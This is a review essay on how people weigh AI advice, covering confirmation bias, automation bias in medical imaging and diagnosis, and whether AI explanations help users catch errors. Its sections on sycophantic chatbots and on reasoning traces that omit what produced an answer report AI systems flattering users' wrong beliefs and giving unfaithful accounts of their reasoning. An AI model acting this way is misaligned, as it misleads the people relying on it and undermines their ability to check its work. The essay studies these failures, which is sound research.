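Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope from their first analysis fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They take this as a sign that time pressure weakened the bias. However, either confirmation bias or a fixed weight on the AI's advice could produce that slope. The simpler explanation is that specialists under time pressure moved further toward the AI's advice, whatever it was, about 44% of the way instead of 35%. Their average reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55.

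### Self-diagnosis with a talking AI

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues tested whether an AI's voice affects confirmation bias. They had 81 people read eight descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard the AI's recommendations, which agreed with their choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, and decided again. One voice sounded human, with breaths and hesitations, and the other was flat and mechanical.

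Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of cases where it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They also took longer to decide after contradiction, with a mean of 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 after agreement.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that people who defer to the AI would change their answers in the same way. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on changes in confidence, arguing that someone equally open to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicted them as they gained when it agreed.

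That argument fails when people can switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 50% likely and B and C are 25% each, and the AI is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 15% of the time. If the AI says A, Bayes' rule raises A to 82%. If it says B, B rises to 61% and A drops to 26%, so the person should switch to B. An unbiased person's confidence in their chosen diagnosis therefore rises in both cases, by 32 points after agreement and by 11 after contradiction.

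The participants' answers partly fit this. Those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one (by 0.24 points), while those who kept theirs became less confident (by 0.36). The average of −0.09 combines the two groups. The loss of 0.36 is much smaller than the gain of 0.96, which could be a sign of bias. But the people whose confidence in their first answer fell furthest had probably switched, which would make the loss among those who stayed look small. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell whether people switched in the right cases.

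The voice made no clear difference to any of these results, although participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. In other experiments on AI advice, participants' trust also did not match their behaviour.

### When the user's belief is in the question

The pathologists' AI produced its estimates without seeing theirs. But a user's question to a chatbot often reveals what they believe, and the answer may lean toward that belief. Confirmation bias can then come from the answer itself, even if the user weighs it fairly.

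Leading questions are common. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that, in real conversations about health, about 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading, like "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?" Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied the same habit in people using search engines and chatbots. Prompting users to correct for their narrow searches did little. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers led people to revise their beliefs more, though the revised beliefs were not necessarily more accurate.

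A chatbot may also be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how far this can distort a diagnosis. The researchers turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations in which one language model played the patient and another the doctor. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, but still mentioned the rest.

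The biased simulated patient lowered the accuracy of all six models that played the doctor. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among four options. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the patient was unusually stubborn. A reasoning model of the same generation, o1-mini, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

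By these figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo endorsed the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of conversations and Gemini 1.5 Pro in about 16%. The more often a chatbot endorses wrong beliefs, the weaker its agreement is as evidence. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's belief 95% of the time when the belief is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement then favors the belief by only 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1, while its disagreement counts against the belief by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure should rise to only 93% if the chatbot agrees, but drop to 53% if it disagrees. People who don't know that a chatbot is sycophantic will give its agreement too much weight and its objections too little.

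Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a chatbot that favors a user's hypothesis can mislead even a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Suppose a user tells a chatbot their hypothesis and asks for more evidence. If the chatbot picks examples because they fit the hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user grows steadily more confident even though the examples did not test the hypothesis. Across many such users, the share who believe each hypothesis stays the same on average, so they become more certain without getting closer to the truth as a group.

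Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic task by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot then gave them further examples, all of which obeyed the true rule:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
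|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. When people saw random examples instead, their confidence fell by more than half the scale, so they took contrary evidence seriously when they got it. The failure came mostly from what the chatbot showed people rather than from how they weighed it. However, the task makes contrary evidence easy to weigh, because a single counterexample disproves a rule, and evidence about a diagnosis or a political question is rarely so decisive.

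Experiments on personal and political questions also find harm from agreeable chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In their experiments, talking to a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people less willing to resolve it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) studied 3,285 people's conversations with chatbots about four political topics and concluded that agreeable chatbots may create "echo chambers".

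These experiments don't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves people more biased than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, and that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without AI.

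The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it, by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting points rose to 77% and the gap was about the same as without AI.

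Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for the sycophancy they are used to and still learn from the rest of the conversation. The 38% of the chatbot's points that went against a user's leaning may include some the user had not considered. In line with this, the gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments, and less among people who used AI less than once a week. In Batista and Griffiths' task, by contrast, the uninstructed chatbot seems to have offered few examples that went against a user's guess.

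Moving closer together does not necessarily improve decisions, and many of the 30 decisions were matters of taste or morals. In those with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it mostly told people what they already thought.

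## Overtrust: accepting wrong AI answers

People can accept a wrong answer from an AI even when they have no opinion of their own for it to confirm. They may overtrust the AI, believing it is more reliable than it is, or they may show automation bias, following its output instead of checking other information they have. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A busy person may skip a check on a system they know to be poor, and someone who overtrusts a system may still be careful enough to check everything.

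*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in users of medical decision software. The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines for clinicians. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine after a false fire alarm, although the temperature gauge reads normal. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a pilot misses a fuel leak on the gauges because no alarm has sounded.

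By these definitions, a wrong decision made with a machine's help shows automation bias only if the person had information pointing the other way and neglected it because of the machine. To show this, researchers need to know what people would have done without the machine.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The mammography experiment that Sánchez considers the clearest lacks that comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a grade for each image, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

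| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

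These figures set bounds on how well each group told right suggestions from wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and at most 80.2% of the wrong ones, so they may have followed the system just as often when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists accepted at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions, at least 28 percentage points below their acceptance rate for right ones. Each group may have accepted fewer wrong suggestions than these maximums, because the scale has several grades and a radiologist can choose a wrong grade that the system did not suggest.

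The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from about 80% to 20% therefore reflects both the help people got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, and some of the 12 images may have been hard to grade even without AI.

The radiologists also had reason to trust the system. Someone who starts with no idea of its accuracy, and recognises that its first ten suggestions are all right, should expect it to be right 11 times in 12, or 92% of the time, by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After that, the system was right only 70% of the time. Sánchez notes that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment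 shows that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

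The false alarms clearly influenced the inexperienced readers, though each group had only three people. But a higher rating did not necessarily mean that a reader had diagnosed an aneurysm, and readers can reasonably be more suspicious of a spot that a usually reliable AI has marked.

The influence may also not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever label it carried.

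### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Errors of omission are harder to notice, because there is no wrong suggestion to reject. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues in which ten readers of screening mammograms interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

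The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also looked at these cases slightly less closely, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47 and resting their gaze on each point for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

But on cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. They may have learned to dismiss weak marks, or the AI may have made them less willing to recall patients in general, which would also explain some of the missed cancers.

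The absence of a mark is evidence too. Suppose a reader thinks a spot has a 30% chance of being cancer, and the AI marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless spots. If the AI leaves this spot unmarked, the chance falls to about 6%. In the experiment, however, the AI had marked only 65% of the cancers. At that rate, the chance falls only to 18%. A reader who expected the AI to mark 90% of cancers would dismiss too many spots, even if they reasoned correctly from that belief.

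### Physicians with faulty chatbot advice

Chatbots explain their recommendations in fluent prose, which may make their mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

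Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The second group received faulty advice on only half of its cases, so its scores on those cases were probably about 28 points lower, assuming the faulty advice did not affect the other cases.

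But the trial doesn't show that faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Both groups had access to ChatGPT (Akhtar et al., 2025, trial registration, *Trust or Verify?*), so some of the gap between them may come from the benefit of good advice. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

Physicians can also make too little use of a chatbot. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Being more sceptical of all advice would probably not have helped these physicians.

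*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more selective warning on 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, so they may have scored higher just by following it, without examining the recommendations more carefully.

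### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people who had a chatbot with people who worked alone. They add AI to fast and slow thinking as "System 3", a kind of reasoning that happens outside the brain. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. This differs from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep reasoning themselves.

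Across three experiments, including a small online replication, 1,372 people answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants given access to a chatbot, GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

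In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination was about 13 points.

The 79.8% includes mistakes people would have made anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that already seemed intuitively right. Since Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, we can estimate how many mistakes the chatbot added. Access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on puzzles where its answer was wrong, though people consulted it on only 52.8% of those. If access had no effect when people didn't consult the chatbot, it added about 27 mistakes per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People accepted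 about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so they would have made about 53 of those mistakes without the chatbot.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), from the business school where Shaw and Nave work, concludes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for those working alone.

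Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Measured against the share of puzzles they got right, people working alone were overconfident by about 20 points and those with the chatbot by about 26. Better performance therefore accounts for nearly half of the rise in confidence.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when its answer was right, but only 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. There was no clear evidence that the limit changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

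The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination, when consulted | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
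| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just making them reject more advice. People who got payment and feedback also solved many more puzzles without the chatbot, so they may have spotted its mistakes because they were working out more of the answers themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Among people who got both, average accuracy was 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, so access to the chatbot no longer improved accuracy.

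The chatbot's influence also varied with personal traits. Across the experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. That ratio was larger for people who trusted AI more, and smaller for people with a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) or higher scores on a short intelligence test. But people answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have influenced the trust they reported. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers when they did consult it.

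### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined whether people would rather give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as withholding an answer.

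In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for withholding an answer. The table gives the share of answers withheld.

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
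| 3: reminders of the payment rule | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always visible | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among unpaid participants, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

Payment reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the third experiment, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and got 16% right, while unpaid participants consulted it on 5.3 and got 11% right. The shares of right and wrong answers imply that paid participants lost about 36 cents each over the six questions if they had the AI, and about 3 cents if they didn't.

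Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. They never saw the model's name, and the researchers found that better-known models, including GPT-5.5, were frequently correct on all but the hardest question. Unpaid participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so they had a reason to use the AI's answer if they thought it might be right. Even for paid participants, answering was worthwhile if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The confidence ratings show that people badly overtrusted this AI on these questions, but they don't show that people's expectations were unreasonable.

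Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an AI's answer reads fluently, people need less certainty before they will respond, which amounts to a lower threshold for answering. However, a rise in confidence from 30 to 76 would lead people to answer many more questions even if the threshold stayed the same. Researchers could test for a lower threshold by comparing equally confident people with and without the AI, to see whether those with it are still less likely to say "I don't know".

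### Confidence and failure to check

Some studies count any agreement with wrong AI advice as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does so whenever a trainee radiologist's grade or recommendation matches the AI's incorrect suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Shaw and Nave's classification has a similar problem, because they did not observe whether anyone checked the chatbot's reasoning. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. In another 19.7% of these cases, people rejected the answer and got the puzzle right, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. But a person can check carefully and still be fooled, so some of the cases classified as surrender may have involved checking. Shaw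 and Nave also accept that surrender is not inherently irrational.

Whether it was reasonable to defer to an AI depends on what people believed about it and what they had a chance to learn. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought an AI was more accurate delegated more decisions to it. After seeing new evidence of its accuracy, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. People can therefore act sensibly on their beliefs and still overtrust an AI after seeing it fail.

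Shaw and Nave's participants also learned little about the chatbot from feedback. The chatbot was available on six puzzles, and someone who consulted it on half of them would see only one or two wrong answers. If they had previously seen a chatbot get nine out of ten answers right, and now saw one right answer and one wrong one, they should still expect it to be right 83% of the time (10 out of 12). That is better than the 64% that people with payment and feedback scored without it.

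Higher confidence is also limited as evidence of overtrust, because anyone who believes an AI is reliable should feel surer after consulting it. Shaw and Nave's third experiment provides stronger evidence, because people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They evidently didn't notice most of its mistakes, which could be because the mistakes were convincing or because people hadn't looked for them.

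People's stated reasons are of some help in separating these explanations. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a grade after seeing an AI's output gave mixed reasons, including that it had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Such self-reports may be unreliable, as Wang and colleagues found with review summaries.

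Failure to check is closer to the definition of automation bias, but even this can be reasonable. A check is worth making if:

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check corrects the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

In the paid film experiments, replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. Someone who was 76% sure of the AI's answer could expect to gain at most about 5 cents from checking it, and the question contained nothing to check it against. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone can check the answer by adding the two prices. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. A radiologist can check the AI's answer against the image on the screen, and missing a cancer can be fatal, so skipping the check is much harder to justify.

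Chen and colleagues' eye-tracking provides the most direct evidence in these experiments that people checked less, but the changes were small. In a stronger test, researchers would tell people how accurate the AI is, put contradicting information one click away, and record who opens it. If people checked no more often when the AI was less accurate or mistakes had worse consequences, sensibly saving effort could not explain their behaviour.

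## Showing users the AI's explanation or reasoning

People tend to skip a check that takes more effort than it is worth. If an AI shows the reasons for its answer, users might be able to check those reasons faster than they could solve the problem themselves. Older systems highlight the words or facts that most influenced the answer. Chatbots can also write a justification after answering, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Before answering, reasoning models produce a long step-by-step text called a reasoning trace, which users may see in full or in summary.

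For any of these displays to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, four premises have to hold:

1. People read the reasoning.
2. The reasoning looks different when the answer is wrong.
3. People can spot the difference with less effort than solving the problem would take.
4. People act on the difference when they spot it.

Showing the AI's reasoning helps people reject a wrong answer only if several steps all succeed, so a low success rate at any step limits the benefit. Suppose people read the reasoning 60% of the time, half of wrong answers come with a visible flaw in the reasoning, readers notice 60% of those flaws, and they then reject the answer 80% of the time. Showing the reasoning would lead people to reject about 14% of wrong answers (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8).

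The same display may also persuade people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found various answers to common-sense questions. Reasons a language model wrote for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people hardly need an AI's help with common sense. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation than when they appeared alone.

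### Earlier explanations and their average effect

Researchers first tested the argument on simpler AI systems. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested explanations on beer and book reviews, which people had to judge as positive or negative, and on the law-school questions described earlier. Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy compared with showing only how confident the AI was. For beer reviews and law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes without help.

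*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that explanations fail when they don't make the AI's advice easier to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where tracing a route by eye is slow. It also made people more accurate in those mazes, so they had not just become more sceptical of the AI. Writing the same path out in words ("left, up, right") didn't help.

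In a small follow-up, the highlight changed colour where the AI's path went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers had made every wrong path cross a wall, so wrong answers always looked different. Few real explanations contain a flaw that appears whenever the answer is wrong and that anyone can recognise.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on explanations from explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks, where people choose among set options. The table gives effects in standard deviations, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

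| Comparison | Effect on performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person who sees explanations outscores one who sees only the AI's answer about 52.5% of the time. Even this may be an overestimate, because the weakest studies reported the largest gains. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

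The type of explanation made no clear difference. Highlighting influential features had an effect of 0.11, showing similar examples 0.07, and showing what would have changed the AI's answer −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, because an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept the AI's advice will help or hurt depending on how often the AI is right. The meta-analysis also does not cover the reasoning traces that chatbots now display, which give readers far more to check than a few highlighted words.

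### How much people read

Researchers usually record what people decide but seldom what they read. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's output. In a sample of comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others said they used the highlights to skim the text faster. These figures are rough, because people may not mention everything they did.

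Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recorded whether people opened the sources behind an AI's answer. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as one about whether a windmill can ever produce the energy it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a figure for its certainty, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third no explanation.

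| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination | 37 points | 37 points | 39 points |

People with explanations opened fewer documents than people without them, and were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants reported using the explanations in about 60% of their decisions, so they seem to have read them, partly in place of the evidence. This saved some effort without measurable harm here. It could do more harm if an explanation misrepresented its sources, because fewer people would open the documents and find out.

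The high reading rates partly reflect how Warren and colleagues designed the task. In a trial run, people read the documents and often ignored the AI, so the researchers set a five-minute limit and asked about the AI's verdict rather than the claim. The documents were also one click away on the same page. Earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues found that 10% to 28% of people click when an AI only links to outside sources.

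A reasoning trace is often much longer than these explanations, so people may read less of it. The evidence therefore supports the first premise better for short explanations than for full traces.

### Whether wrong answers come with worse reasoning

An AI's explanation can reveal that its answer is wrong by contradicting it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to 12 factual questions. In one justification, ChatGPT agreed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

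A contradiction in an AI's explanation is a useful warning, but finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right. If half of an AI's answers are wrong and a quarter of the wrong ones come with a contradiction, a careful check that finds none lowers the chance of a mistake only from 50% to 43%. A reader who takes a consistent explanation as proof of a right answer will accept too many wrong answers.

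An experiment with 308 people found that adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% when there were no sources. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that the explanations also raised reliance on wrong answers, though contradictions reduced it.

Reasoning can also look sound because it omits what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats these as separate qualities, since an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a hint in a question's wording might lead a model to an answer, and the model might then generate a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint.

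*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning steps affect a model's answer, cites several earlier papers for the view that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably match its internal reasoning. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which the correctness of the written reasoning was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the written reasoning rather than the original, so what users read is even further removed from the model's computation.

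How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on what the user wants to check. If the trace contains a complete proof, the proof establishes the answer however the model arrived at it. Unfaithfulness is more of a problem for a bank employee who wants to know whether an AI rejected a loan because of the applicant's postcode. It is also a problem for anyone who assumes that the model checked its work because the trace appears to show it doing so.

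### Noticing a flaw

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in an AI's reasoning to see which ones people would notice. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable and the steps leading to that verdict. Some participants saw sound reasoning. Others saw reasoning in which the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that was not in the picture or description.

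| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but overlooked most missing steps. This is a problem for the third premise, because missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six AI models had produced on their own. To notice a missing step, a reader has to know what should have been there. Some of the missing steps may have been harmless, since people often leave out obvious ones.

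People may notice fewer flaws than this in ordinary use, because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. The flaws were also fairly easy to find. Someone can spot an invented detail by looking at the picture, but may need to know a good deal of physics to find a mistake in a physics derivation, and checking the reasoning then takes nearly as much work as solving the problem.

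Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "perhaps" for a hedged tone and "definitely" for a confident one. Participants reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone did not clearly affect their trust or their agreement with the verdict.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but their percentages for each tone appear to include people who saw sound reasoning. The detection rates for the three flawed versions alone average 58%, well above the rate for any tone. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

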